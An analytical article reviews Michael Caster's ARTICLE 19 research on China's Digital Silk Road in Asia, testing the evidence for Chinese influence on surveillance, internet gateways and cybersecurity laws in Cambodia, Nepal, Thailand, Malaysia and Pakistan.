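# Michael Caster's ARTICLE 19 research on China's Digital Silk Road in Asia

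## Michael Caster's reports and what they mean by the Digital Silk Road

The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure building, lending and cooperation agreements abroad. It includes undersea cables, mobile networks, satellite navigation, cloud computing, payment apps and surveillance cameras, as well as the training and policy advice that Chinese agencies and companies offer other governments. Michael Caster heads the Global China Programme of ARTICLE 19, a London-based organisation that defends freedom of expression. He and his colleagues have produced two reports on how this cooperation affects internet freedom in seven Asian countries.

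ARTICLE 19 was founded in 1987 and is named after the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects free expression. Caster came to the subject through human rights work in China. According to the biography attached to his 2026 essay, *Autocrats Are Collaborating on Next-Generation Internet Controls*, he lived there twice between 2008 and 2014 and worked with the underground human rights movement. He also co-founded Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group that focuses on China.

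Caster laid out his argument to the editor Justin Hendrix in June 2024, in *Understanding the Digital Silk Road* (2024). In his account, many countries lack good networks, and Chinese companies build them because other donors have left much of that need unmet. Governments then need rules for running the new networks, and China helps with those through official exchanges, training and memoranda of understanding, which are cooperation agreements that are usually non-binding and often unpublished. Governments that want tighter control can use China's rules as a model. As more countries adopt Chinese technology and rules, China can more easily present them as normal practice at the United Nations and in standards bodies.

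Hardly anyone disputes the first step. Catherine Tai of the Center for International Private Enterprise, who joined the same interview, said that developing countries welcome the Chinese offer because they can afford it. The claim about repression depends on the later steps, which need evidence from each country.

### Two reports, seven countries

The first report, *The Digital Silk Road* (ARTICLE 19, 2024), covers Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal and Thailand in about 80 pages. It is dated March 2024, but ARTICLE 19 released it that April. The second, *Cybersecurity with Chinese Characteristics* (ARTICLE 19, 2025), covers Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam in nearly 60 pages. It focuses more narrowly on cybersecurity laws and institutions, and adds a chapter on Taiwan as an alternative.

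ARTICLE 19 lists only itself on the imprint pages of the two reports and names no funder there. The Diplomat, in *The Danger of China's Digital Silk Road* (2024), identified Caster, then the organisation's Asia Digital Programme Manager, as lead author of the first report. He and Liu I-Chen, ARTICLE 19's Asia Programme Officer, presented the second in an interview with Filip Noubel, *How China's model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia* (2025), and on a podcast by Ghost Island Media in Taiwan.

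Caster's later work goes beyond these seven countries. In February 2026 ARTICLE 19 released *Tightening the Net*, a study of Chinese support for internet control in Iran, with Caster as lead author. According to Iran International's *China's digital playbook helps shape Iran's online repression* (2026), the study traces the cooperation back to at least 2010. In his essay, Caster writes that China's direct role in Iran's January 2026 shutdown is not known, and argues instead that China's influence built up over years. Another ARTICLE 19 report, *Going Global* (2025), deals with China's repression of protesters abroad and has little to do with networks.

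None of the seven country studies covers a Central Asian state, although the region borders China and buys a lot of Chinese technology. ARTICLE 19 ran a digital rights programme in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in 2021 and 2022, which produced four country reports (2022), but that work is separate from the Digital Silk Road series. The German Marshall Fund's *Russia and China in Central Asia's Technology Stack* (2025) covers Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. Its main finding is that governments there draw mainly on Chinese technology but on *Russian* models of regulation. This complicates a simple version of Caster's argument, because a Chinese network does not by itself explain a repressive law. CapsUnlock (2026) has since examined China's part in Kazakhstan's infrastructure and internet governance.

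The most substantial later work on Nepal comes from the news agency AP. Its reporters investigated Chinese surveillance technology in the country using thousands of Nepali procurement documents, leaked government and corporate papers, and interviews with more than 40 people. They had far more documentary evidence than ARTICLE 19 had for its Nepal chapter.

### What counts as the Digital Silk Road

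Caster told Hendrix that the term "Digital Silk Road" has no uniform definition, and he called the initiative a patchwork of priorities, investments and strategies. ARTICLE 19 therefore wrote its own definition for the 2024 report, with three "interrelated elements".

ARTICLE 19 traces the Digital Silk Road to China's domestic industrial policy. China builds up its own technology industry to free itself from foreign suppliers and to spread technical standards that favour Chinese companies abroad. ARTICLE 19 argues that because the Communist Party has organisations inside these companies, and Chinese law obliges them to assist the security services, a government that signs a deal with one of them is "effectively in partnership" with the Party.

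The reports' definition of the Digital Silk Road includes cables, satellites and cloud computing, but also online shopping, payment services and the exchanges that China arranges for foreign regulators, technicians and journalists. The remaining element is a model of governance in which the state controls the internet and uses censorship and surveillance. China promotes this model in standards bodies and at its own gatherings, such as the World Internet Conference.

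ARTICLE 19 discusses Alipay and WeChat Pay as part of the Digital Silk Road's expansion, noting that they first courted Chinese tourists in the region and then a wider public. This is a broad use of the term, since a market trader in Bangkok can put up an Alipay code for Chinese visitors without any government agreement, Chinese loan or change in Thai law. ARTICLE 19 worries about the payment data, calling it "plausible" that China would share such data with allied authoritarian governments and adding that nobody can rule this out without more transparency. That is a reason to ask questions about the apps, but it isn't evidence that anyone has misused the data.

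ARTICLE 19 does not say whether a project must show all three elements or only one to count as part of the Digital Silk Road. The trader's code would not count if all three were required, because it brings no new rules on speech or surveillance to Thailand. If one is enough, nearly everything a Chinese technology company does abroad counts. The report's examples follow the looser reading. The Cambodia chapter, for example, includes Xiaomi's distribution of mobile phones.

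The supplier's nationality is the firmest limit on what counts as part of the Digital Silk Road. ARTICLE 19 urges Thailand to end partnerships with Israel's NSO Group and Russia's NtechLab, whose technologies it links to human rights abuses, but these companies are outside the Digital Silk Road however governments use their products. Caster points out that China relied heavily on an American company, Cisco, to build the Great Firewall, its national system for filtering and blocking internet traffic.

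A wide definition is a useful guide to where to look, but a poor basis for calculating totals. For example, ARTICLE 19's history of the Digital Silk Road includes a 2020 plan to invest US$1.4 trillion in digital infrastructure over six years. That plan was for China's own economy, so the figure doesn't measure spending abroad.

### Cyber sovereignty and multistakeholder governance

The model of governance in the definition is based on cyber sovereignty, or digital sovereignty, the principle that each state may govern the internet within its borders as it chooses. ARTICLE 19 traces the Chinese version to a 2010 government white paper. At a conference in Budapest in 2012, China proposed five principles for international cooperation and put cyber sovereignty first. In a 2022 white paper, China called it a "natural extension of national sovereignty in cyberspace".

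The principle prescribes no particular law, so a government could invoke it to keep citizens' medical records away from foreign companies or to block a newspaper. ARTICLE 19 objects that it leaves this choice to the state, while human rights law protects expression and privacy regardless of frontiers. The organisation also expects the internet to split along national lines if enough governments act on the principle. China's foreign ministry said in 2023 that it opposed such fragmentation.

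In multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers and civil society help make internet rules alongside governments. China prefers multilateral governance, in which states negotiate with each other. Caster takes care to distinguish the two similar-sounding terms. He told Ghost Island Media that when Chinese officials speak of multilateralism, they are denying civil society, academics and the technology sector "a seat at the table".

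ARTICLE 19 acknowledges that cyber sovereignty is gaining support in the Global South among countries that want an alternative to American technological dominance. Hendrix asked Caster whether governments in the region hear "internet freedom" as a code word for Western influence. Caster answered that repressive states make this argument while their populations want to speak freely online, and he noted that a Chinese diplomat, P. C. Chang, helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. His answer addresses the charge that human rights are a Western invention, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about American dominance, which a government could make in good faith. Tai raised a practical difficulty. She found no genuine civil society groups from China or Russia at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which is meant to include everyone.

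### From the 2014 plan to "small yet smart"

According to ARTICLE 19, the first real reference to a Digital Silk Road was in a 2014 plan by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for connecting China's infrastructure with that of neighbouring countries. In the same year, China set up the Cyberspace Administration of China, its main internet regulator and censor, and held the first World Internet Conference. The Digital Silk Road was formally launched in March 2015, when the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, published a white paper on the Belt and Road. The paper called for faster construction of cross-border cables and satellite networks and for wider cooperation on information technology.

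China has since hosted three Belt and Road Forums, which are summits for its partners. At the first, in 2017, Cambodia signed 13 agreements with China, some on telecommunications equipment and satellite services. The second, in 2019, ended with a set of technical standards agreements and a joint communiqué on digital infrastructure, online commerce and smart cities. The leaders of Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal and Thailand joined the communiqué.

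At the third Belt and Road Forum, in October 2023, China launched an initiative on the global governance of artificial intelligence and promised closer digital cooperation with Pakistan, Indonesia and Thailand. Xi Jinping also signalled a shift from very large construction projects to "small yet smart" ones. Caster reads this as a sign that digital work will take up a larger share of the Belt and Road, though he acknowledged to Hendrix that some of the smaller projects involve electric vehicles and green technology.

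### Sources, interviews and two indexes

For each country in the 2024 report, the researchers collected media reports and other open sources, then asked civil society experts there to corroborate and prioritize the material. Each chapter therefore focuses on the partnerships that local groups found "most prominent and concerning". Some of these experts spoke anonymously, which is understandable in places where critics of China's role have faced reprisals. In one account from August 2023, Cambodian activists told ARTICLE 19 that internet providers, especially EZECOM, were increasingly making customers buy Huawei routers instead of letting them choose among brands as before.

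This method can establish that a company announced a contract, that a minister praised the Chinese model or that a law contains a certain article. Local experts also notice things that the international press misses. The method is weaker for the router story, which gives readers no name, document or number of customers to check, though receipts from a few dozen households would help settle it. When agreements are unpublished, the researchers can often show that two governments signed a memorandum, but seldom what is in it.

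The choice of cases matters more. ARTICLE 19 picked the three countries in the 2025 report "to show how PRC [People's Republic of China] authoritarian models are spreading", and it chose the material for the 2024 chapters according to what concerned it. Cases chosen this way can illustrate how influence works, but not how common it is or whether a country that buys Chinese networks is more likely to censor than a similar country that buys from Ericsson or Nokia. Answering those questions would also require studying countries with plenty of Chinese equipment and no new controls. ARTICLE 19 itself describes the 2024 report as "in no way exhaustive".

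The reports use two rankings to give context for the countries they study. One, the China Index from the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, compares countries by their exposure to Chinese influence in technology and other fields, such as the media, universities, the economy and the military. Pakistan ranked first and Cambodia second when ARTICLE 19 wrote its 2024 report, and the 2025 report lists Indonesia as seventh. The index covers so many fields that a country may rank high because of its trade or military ties.

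The other ranking is ARTICLE 19's own Global Expression Report, which assesses the right to free expression and information around the world each year, regardless of who strengthens or restricts it. In the edition that the 2024 report uses, Malaysia and Nepal count as "restricted" and Cambodia and Thailand as "in crisis".

The two rankings suggest that Chinese influence and censorship go together, but neither measures whether one causes the other. ARTICLE 19 writes that Thailand's democratic decline began before the Digital Silk Road, and that partnerships with China then supplied "tools and templates" for digital repression.

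## Networks and surveillance equipment from Chinese companies

Caster argues that a government buying from Chinese suppliers exposes its citizens to Beijing, because the Communist Party has a hold on technology companies, Chinese law requires them to assist the security services, and their equipment gives them access to data or control over traffic. The same equipment can also expose people to their own government, since local police run the cameras and local officials give orders to the phone companies. This can happen without any data reaching China, and the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for exposure to Beijing.

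### The Party inside the companies

A Party organisation is a group of Communist Party members inside a company. It answers to higher Party officials, and China's Company Law requires firms to accommodate its activities. According to a Chinese survey cited by ARTICLE 19, nearly 93 per cent of the country's top 500 companies had one by 2018. ARTICLE 19 estimates that the share is "likely now at 100 per cent". In 2020 the Party's central office called on private firms in strategic industries to "unswervingly follow the Party" and to take part in the Belt and Road.

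The existence of these Party organisations is easier to document than any control they exercise. ARTICLE 19 points to Zhou Daiqi, a Huawei executive who was also Party secretary and often represented the company in that role at high-level talks and signings, which suggests that the post was influential. But every executive at a Samsung chip venture in Suzhou was also a Party member in 2018, and ARTICLE 19 treats Samsung as a competitor of Huawei and ZTE, not as a proxy for the Party.

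Jack Ma, co-founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for several months after angering senior leaders. ARTICLE 19 says he later gave up control of Alibaba Group under pressure from regulators, but the Reuters and Bloomberg stories it links to are about Ant Group, the payments firm affiliated with Alibaba. The episode shows how severely the Party can punish an owner. It also suggests that Ma had not been obedient enough beforehand, which fits badly with the idea that such companies are simply "extensions of the Party".

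### What Chinese law can compel

Huawei, ZTE and Alibaba say they are independent and pose no risk of colluding with Chinese intelligence. ARTICLE 19 calls these "empty assurances", partly because Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help, and Article 16 lets their officers enter restricted premises, question people and read or collect files.

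Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University defended China's National Intelligence Law in the Financial Times, arguing that foreigners often misunderstand Article 7 and that their fears of Party influence on companies are "overblown". The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) disputed this, citing the bloody history of asking ordinary Chinese citizens to defend the state against unspecified threats. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, an essay from the legal site Lawfare reposted by WITA, raises a more practical worry. The law allows the authorities to punish anyone who "obstructs" intelligence work, but doesn't make clear whether merely failing to help counts as obstruction.

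According to the Lawfare essay, the law also covers intelligence work at home and abroad, in defence of almost any national interest. Permission for Chinese agencies to work abroad doesn't settle whether a Huawei subsidiary in Kathmandu, which must also obey Nepali law, has to do what they ask. In practice, Chinese officers can enter an office in Shenzhen more easily than one in Nepal. But if staff in China can log in to a foreign network, the company has little protection against a demand for the network's data.

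ARTICLE 19's argument also relies on China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017. Article 28 required network operators to give technical support to the police and security agencies. Article 37, a data localisation rule, required operators of critical information infrastructure to store certain data inside the country. Critical information infrastructure means the networks and systems that a law places under special state control because society depends on them. According to ARTICLE 19, the data localisation duty also binds Chinese companies working abroad on Digital Silk Road projects.

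The text of the law does not support this. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the law as amended in October 2025, the localisation rule in Article 39 covers data from "operations within the People's Republic of China". The old Article 37 had the same limit, as Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* confirms. Article 2 also limits the law to networks inside the country, which narrows the duty to provide technical support, now Article 30. The mistake matters for the Thailand chapter, where ARTICLE 19 writes that Chinese law requires Ant Group to store its data on servers in China. The Cybersecurity Law does not require this for a Thai customer's payments in Bangkok.

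The amendments, in force since 1 January 2026, do extend the law's reach abroad. Article 75 had allowed China to punish people overseas who attacked its critical information infrastructure. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), its replacement, Article 77, covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. The new article could apply to a hacker in Hanoi, but it doesn't specify where Huawei must store Nepali phone records.

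ARTICLE 19's argument has stronger support in the Data Security Law of 2021. Article 35 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or security agencies seek data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Under Article 2, China claims jurisdiction over data handling abroad that harms its interests. Article 26 allows China to retaliate against countries that discriminate against it in data and technology. The government of a small country would have to consider that risk before excluding a Chinese supplier.

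Beijing therefore has legal means to demand data that a Chinese company can access. But ARTICLE 19 documents no case in which a company handed over data from a network in Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal or Thailand. Since any demand would be secret, the lack of known cases does little to show whether any have occurred.

### Phone networks, cables and cloud services

A supplier's access to data depends on what it does. A company that only sells a base station has no routine access to calls, while one that maintains the network remotely may have extensive access. A cloud provider holds its customers' data on its own machines, and the operator of a cable landing station can interfere with its traffic, although encryption hides much of the content. ARTICLE 19 seldom distinguishes between these roles, and many of the agreements that would help to do so are unpublished.

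All three large telecoms in Nepal, Nepal Telecom, Ncell and Smartcell, use Chinese equipment. Ncell's chief executive said in 2021 that ZTE had met 60 per cent of the company's wireless needs over more than a decade. Ncell also worked with Huawei on a US$15.1 million data centre, which it describes as the country's largest.

Nepal depended entirely on India for internet bandwidth until January 2018, when a fibre link to China gave the landlocked country a second source. The Nepali researcher Mahesh Kumar Kushwaha discussed the link at a January 2025 forum where Caster also spoke. *China, BRI and Implications on Digital Governance* (Hlynenko, 2025) reports that Kushwaha also noted criticism of the Chinese telecom contracts over security and a lack of competitive bidding.

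ARTICLE 19 writes that Huawei is the only authorised cloud provider in Cambodia. But the Khmer Times article it links to describes Huawei as the *first* one, which does not rule out others.

ARTICLE 19 is more careful about the Asia–Africa–Europe 1 (AAE-1) cable, one of two undersea cables serving Cambodia when it wrote its report. Cambodian Fibre Optic Cable Network runs the landing station. Its parent is HyalRoute of Singapore, whose major shareholders include Shenzhen Kuang-Chi Group, a Chinese technology firm. The United States put Kuang-Chi under export restrictions in 2020 for enabling human rights abuses in China. The ownership links are documented, but Kuang-Chi's influence over the cable's operation is only an inference. ARTICLE 19 presents no evidence that Kuang-Chi has interfered with the traffic.

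Thailand's largest mobile operator, AIS, signed an agreement with Huawei to build 5G infrastructure and had half of the country's 5G users by the end of 2022. ZTE supplies its rival, True. China Mobile, a Chinese state company, bought 18 per cent of True in 2014 but had cut its stake to just under 8 per cent by March 2023.

More than half of the eight undersea cables landing in Thailand are at least partly Chinese-owned. ARTICLE 19 warns that another cable, with a capacity of 160 terabits per second, would support "advanced surveillance and internet controls", but acknowledges that Google's Dunant cable across the Atlantic carries more than 250. A fast cable helps hospitals and people streaming films as much as censors, so capacity is poor evidence of a threat, and ownership and operating rights are more informative.

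Malaysia does not fit a simple account of Chinese dominance. In 2019 Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad said he wanted to use Huawei's technology "as much as possible". Two years later, under a different government, a state agency chose Sweden's Ericsson over Huawei, ZTE and several others to build the national 5G network. ARTICLE 19 attributes that decision more to nationalism than to any wish to resist China.

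Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim questioned the Ericsson deal in late 2022. According to ARTICLE 19, his communications minister announced in June 2023 that Huawei would roll out a second network. ARTICLE 19 links to a Bloomberg story with the more cautious headline that Malaysia was staying open to Chinese firms in the rollout.

ARTICLE 19 suggests that Chinese persuasion influenced the change, noting that the announcement followed Anwar's state visit to Beijing in March 2023. But Anwar had begun questioning the deal months before the visit. Huawei and ZTE had been lobbying hard, and a government might also want a second network just to end a monopoly. Malaysia shows that a country can choose a European supplier and still keep working with Chinese ones. CelcomDigi, the country's largest wireless operator, confirmed partnerships with both Huawei and ZTE in 2023.

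BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, offers text messaging and user tracking as well as positioning. Chinese police carry BeiDou terminals that combine location data with fingerprint and identity checks. In 2020, Cambodia signed an unpublished memorandum on using the system, and it has reportedly deployed several hundred devices. Thailand became BeiDou's first overseas partner in 2013, and Thai experts told ARTICLE 19 that the cooperation has mainly concerned geographic information. The fear that either country will use BeiDou to track people is an inference from what the system can do.

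### Cameras and Tibetans in Nepal

Police in Nepal operated 1,249 surveillance cameras in 2019, and an internal police study set out a plan for more than 21,000 in the Kathmandu Valley. Some people told ARTICLE 19 that many of the existing cameras probably didn't work. Others inferred from the number of cameras around Buddhist sites that Tibetans were the main target. Nepal's procurement records are not public, so ARTICLE 19 had to infer China's role from clues. For example, a journalist who visited the police control room saw a large screen of Chinese text with the heading "China–Nepal".

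The Associated Press investigation mentioned in the previous section, *US tech enabled China's surveillance empire*, appeared in December 2025 and filled much of this gap. Its reporters found that Hikvision, Dahua, Uniview and other Chinese companies make nearly all the cameras in Nepal. Many come with facial recognition and software that can follow one person through a crowd. Most of the cameras in Kathmandu feed into a police building with a sign that reads "With the compliments of the Ministry of Public Security of China".

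The best evidence that China influenced what the equipment was for comes from police radios in Nepal. In 2013 China gave Nepal a US$5.5 million radio system from Hytera, a partly state-owned company. A retired Nepali officer, who collected the radios from Tibet and spoke anonymously, told the Associated Press that Nepal had wanted the system only in its two biggest cities. China also wanted coverage near the Tibetan border. Nepal agreed, and installed the radios in a district with a road that Tibetan refugees use. Nepal had first considered American radios, which would have served the police equally well but cost much more, and an American seller would presumably have had less interest in border coverage.

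Police added 35 night-vision cameras around the Boudhanath stupa in Kathmandu after a Tibetan monk set himself on fire there in 2013. Rupak Shrestha, who studied surveillance in Nepal, told the Associated Press that officers received special training to recognise symbols of the Free Tibet movement. Sonam Tashi, a former activist, said police detain likely protesters before sensitive dates, such as the Dalai Lama's birthday. The Tibetan population in Nepal has fallen from over 20,000 to half that or less, and only a handful of refugees now arrive each year. The Tibetan government in exile blames the fall in arrivals on surveillance, tighter border controls and Nepal's warmer relations with China.

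China's foreign ministry called the claim that China works with Nepal to watch Tibetans a "sheer fabrication". Hikvision denied complicity in repression. Huawei, which supplied telecom equipment and servers for an airport in Nepal, said it sells "general-purpose" products.

Tibet Policy Institute's *Nepal, Belt and Road to Big Brother* describes "credible concerns" that the footage reaches China, which is weaker than evidence that it does. A template for Nepali government tenders requires cameras to work with Hik-Connect, a Hikvision cloud service that runs on Amazon's servers. Footage could leave Nepal through this service, but the Associated Press did not report that Chinese agencies had viewed it.

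The closest thing to a case involves the phone app WeChat. Rapke Lama, who lives in a Nepali border village, used it to arrange to meet a friend in Tibet in April 2024, and Chinese police arrested him almost as soon as he crossed the border. He believes the police had read the messages because they knew so precisely where to find him, which is a plausible inference but not confirmed.

In June 2026 the Indian newspaper Daily Kesari reported that Nepal had begun installing Chinese-made thermal cameras on its border with India, and that the cameras can see ten kilometres into Indian territory. The paper also claimed that the cameras run over a Chinese internet network. An Indian daily writing about a sensitive border is weak support for the network claim, which needs confirmation from someone who has examined the system.

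American companies also had a large part in this history. Uniview began as Hewlett-Packard's video surveillance business in China, and Hytera admitted in a 2025 plea agreement that it had stolen technology from Motorola. According to an earlier article from the same news agency in Fortune (2025), American technology laid the foundation for China's surveillance system, and the flow of technology slowed only after outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang, from 2019. Sanctions now come too late to prevent Chinese companies from acquiring the know-how.

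### Cambodia, Malaysia and southern Thailand

China has provided at least 1,000 cameras for Phnom Penh since 2015, and in 2021 Cambodian police announced plans to extend the system nationwide with Chinese support. Anonymous sources told ARTICLE 19 that the footage probably goes to a command centre at police headquarters, and that they believe Huawei and China's Ministry of Public Security trained the officers who manage the system. ARTICLE 19 also reports that "many" people, none of whom it names, claim Huawei equipped a government team to monitor and censor social media.

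The two main examples from Malaysia are mostly announcements rather than working systems. In 2018 a company that trains auxiliary police partnered with the Chinese firm Yitu on body cameras with facial recognition, using faces supplied by the Malaysian police. ARTICLE 19 notes that the project never fully rolled out. A 2019 memorandum with SenseTime for a US$500 million artificial intelligence park lapsed in 2022, although the Malaysian partner remained interested. The United States has restricted trade with both Chinese companies over their role in the surveillance of Uyghurs, which is a serious reason for caution about future deals but not evidence that the lapsed memorandum led to surveillance of Malaysians.

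In 2019 the Thai authorities ordered mobile customers in the country's Malay Muslim south, where an insurgency has killed more than 7,000 people, to re-register their SIM cards with fingerprints and facial recognition data or risk losing service. Elsewhere in Thailand an identity card or passport is enough. The Cross Cultural Foundation, a Thai rights group, has also documented forced DNA collection from Malay Muslims. The Chinese connection to this surveillance is uncertain, and ARTICLE 19 names no Chinese supplier for either programme.

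ARTICLE 19 reports that the Chinese firm Megvii marketed facial recognition to Thai police and gained a local distributor. The US Treasury stated in 2021 that Megvii had exported such software to Thailand. None of this shows that Megvii's software is used in the south, where Thai officials deny using facial recognition cameras. ARTICLE 19 acknowledges that there is no evidence that Thailand directly modelled its treatment of Malay Muslims on Xinjiang.

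The Thai government's demand for surveillance technology extends beyond Chinese suppliers. It bought Pegasus, spyware from Israel's NSO Group that takes over a target's phone, and used it against human rights defenders. Pegasus works whether Huawei or Ericsson built the network, so replacing Chinese equipment would not have protected those people. Thai officials have also met with NtechLab, a Russian facial recognition company under EU sanctions, to discuss smart city projects.

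### Caster's prediction about AI

In April 2025 Caster told Noubel that the region was likely to see "greater adoption of China-style AI enabled techno-authoritarianism". He based this on China signing agreements on AI tools while promoting its own AI rules as best practice. China's internet censor, the Cyberspace Administration, helps write those rules.

China has since added AI to its main cybersecurity law. The new Article 20 provides for state support for AI research and for using AI to strengthen cybersecurity, alongside ethical norms and risk monitoring. The Associated Press found facial recognition and tracking software in wide use in Nepal. But Uniview's first "safe city" cameras were installed in Kathmandu in 2016, which means much of that system is older than the prediction.

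Police in Islamabad, Pakistan, have met to discuss expanding surveillance in the city, which already uses facial recognition cameras, according to the Human Rights Foundation. Officials did not specify which technologies they would expand, and the foundation does not name a Chinese supplier in its account of the meeting. The trend Caster described is visible, but he gave no number or deadline, so almost any new camera contract could seem to prove him right. A better test would compare how many police forces in the region used Chinese facial recognition before April 2025 with how many use it now.

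## Internet gateways, firewalls and cybersecurity laws

Caster claims that China spreads rules as well as equipment. These rules make companies store data within the country, register users under their real names and let the state control traffic centrally. In ARTICLE 19's account, each government decides for itself whether to adopt them. Caster's claim is therefore harder to test than a claim about who made a camera, because a government might have passed the same law without any Chinese advice.

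### Agreements, training and standards

Cooperation agreements often cover both technical help and internet policy. A 2022 memorandum between Malaysia's communications ministry and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for example, covers policy, standards and training on cybersecurity. The same year, Thailand signed a memorandum on cooperation between its cybersecurity agency and the Cyberspace Administration of China. The agreement was announced in Thailand's Royal Gazette, but when ARTICLE 19 asked about it through an intermediary, the Thai foreign ministry denied that it existed.

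Training is another channel. China's national computer emergency team, which responds to cyberattacks, has partnerships in 81 countries. In 2020, Cambodian officials received an invitation to a course in Beijing on 5G that also promoted Chinese 5G policy. According to ARTICLE 19, Huawei agreed with Indonesia's Presidential Staff Office to train 100,000 officials over five years. Much of this training covers cloud computing, 5G or how to respond to a hack, which can be taught without discussing censorship. The course materials would show whether the classes also cover censorship.

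China had also signed 85 agreements on technical standards with 49 countries by 2019, most of them unpublished. Technical standards are shared specifications, such as how a phone connects to a mast. Once a country's networks follow Chinese specifications, Chinese suppliers have an advantage and switching to others costs more. Some standards could affect rights directly, for instance by specifying what a camera records about a face. But ARTICLE 19 does not break down the 85 agreements by subject, so it is unclear how many concern the internet.

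All this shows that officials were in contact. Showing influence on a particular law takes more evidence, such as wording too close to a Chinese law's to be a coincidence, or a drafting document that cites a Chinese model. Without it, it remains possible that a Chinese company only supplied equipment for controls a government already wanted, or that two governments with the same fears wrote similar rules independently.

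### How Cambodia's gateway would work

Internet providers usually have their own connections to networks abroad, so a government that wants to block a website must order each one to do it, and some will comply slowly or incompletely. A national internet gateway routes their international traffic through a point the state controls, where officials can block a site or record visits to it.

Cambodia's sub-decree of February 2021 requires providers to reroute their traffic through a national internet gateway. Article 6 requires gateway operators to cut connections that affect "national income, security, social order, morality, culture, traditions, and customs". That list could cover almost any critical news site. Articles 14 and 16 let officials keep traffic data for a year and punish companies that don't comply. Traffic data normally shows who connected to what and when. Encryption would hide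 the text of most pages, but often not the name of the site.

The system was due to start in February 2022, but the government postponed it days before. In its 2025 report, ARTICLE 19 still writes that Cambodia has "sought to establish" the gateway. Construction of a national data centre, which would help run the gateway, began in July 2023.

Sopheap Chak, a former director of the Cambodian Center for Human Rights, has said that the plan mirrors the Chinese gateway. The government responded to such criticism by saying it had studied models from different countries, but did not name them. It has not named the builder either, though local experts believe it is Huawei or ZTE. Cambodia's digital government policy cites China as a good example, but it dates from 2022, a year after the sub-decree. ARTICLE 19 concedes that Cambodia's secretive lawmaking makes it "impossible to point conclusively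 to China's direct influence".

### Nepal and Thailand

Nepal's cabinet approved a National Cybersecurity Policy in 2023 that proposes a government-owned intranet and a national internet gateway (Strategy 11.25). ARTICLE 19 calls this "a clear echo" of the Great Firewall, but its warning about surveillance applies only if Nepal models the gateway on China's or Cambodia's.

Two years later Nepal blocked much of social media without a gateway. On 4 September 2025 the government ordered providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, because they had not registered with the authorities. Chinese-owned TikTok had registered and stayed online. Young Nepalis already angry about corruption protested in the streets on 8 September, and at least 19 people died that day as police fired on the crowds. The government lifted the block that night, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma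 Oli resigned the next day.

ARTICLE 19 had warned about a social media bill with a similar registration requirement, but the 2025 block relied on Nepali rules and the compliance of Nepali providers. A gateway with good filtering would have made the block harder to get around, which is a reason to worry about Strategy 11.25 regardless of who came up with it.

In Thailand, the military government approved a single internet gateway in August 2015 to control information from abroad. Opponents called it the "Great Firewall of Thailand", and the government dropped the plan that October. Digital minister Chaiwut Thanakamanusorn raised the idea again in early 2022. His successor took no public position, and ARTICLE 19's 2025 report says only that Thailand has "discussed" a gateway.

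Thai law gives the state wide powers even without a national internet gateway. The Computer-Related Crimes Act dates from 2007, long before the Digital Silk Road, although some Thai groups saw Chinese inspiration in its 2017 amendments. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 lets officials copy data and seize devices without a court order in the name of national security. ARTICLE 19 writes that this act is "not necessarily modelled on China's law".

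### Who built Pakistan's firewall

The best evidence that a Chinese company supplied a national firewall comes from Pakistan. When ARTICLE 19 wrote about the country's filter, the Web Management System, it found no public procurement records for a recent upgrade. The telecoms regulator had advertised for a "Next-Generation Firewall" in July 2024, then said the hardware was only for its own internal network. ARTICLE 19 nonetheless concluded that Pakistan was using Chinese technology.

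It was right. The supplier was Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. Fang Binxing, whose work on the Great Firewall earned him the nickname of its "father", set it up in 2018. Hackers published more than 500 gigabytes of the company's internal files in September 2025, after a group of researchers and journalists had studied them. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) summarises the group's findings. The Canadian company Sandvine provided the first version of Pakistan's firewall in 2018. After Sandvine divested in 2023, Geedge built a new one with components from Niagara Networks of the United States and Thales of France.

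According to Amnesty International's *Shadows of control*, a presentation on the same investigation, Geedge's equipment sits at cable landing stations or international exchanges, and an early version reused Sandvine's machines. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn adds that the system covers all the country's telecom providers. It uses deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of data packets as well as their addresses. It can read unencrypted traffic and block virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that people use to get around censorship.

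A separate system intercepts calls, texts and browsing records. The regulator makes phone companies install it, and the army and the intelligence service use it. Amnesty International traced most of the technology to Utimaco of Germany and Datafusion of the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that agents can use it to spy on more than four million people at once. An agent who enters a phone number can follow its owner's calls and location. For encrypted websites, the agent sees which site the person visited but not the content.

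Pakistan wanted a firewall before it had a Chinese supplier, and its interception system came from elsewhere. Geedge was still important because it replaced the Canadian supplier when that company left, which allowed the filtering to continue.

The leak is also relevant to the fear that Chinese equipment gives Beijing access to people's data. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), InterSecLab, one of the groups that studied the files, found that Geedge's staff in China manage clients' systems remotely and that data about the clients' internet users goes to students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This is much stronger evidence than ARTICLE 19 had for phone networks or payment apps. It shows data reaching a state research body, but doesn't show it reaching an intelligence agency.

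The case for Chinese influence on Pakistan's laws is weaker. ARTICLE 19 states that laws like the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act "borrow heavily from the PRC's 2017 Cybersecurity Law". Pakistan passed the act in August 2016, three months before China adopted its law. Pakistani drafters could have read the Chinese drafts, which had been public since 2015, but ARTICLE 19 cites no evidence that they did.

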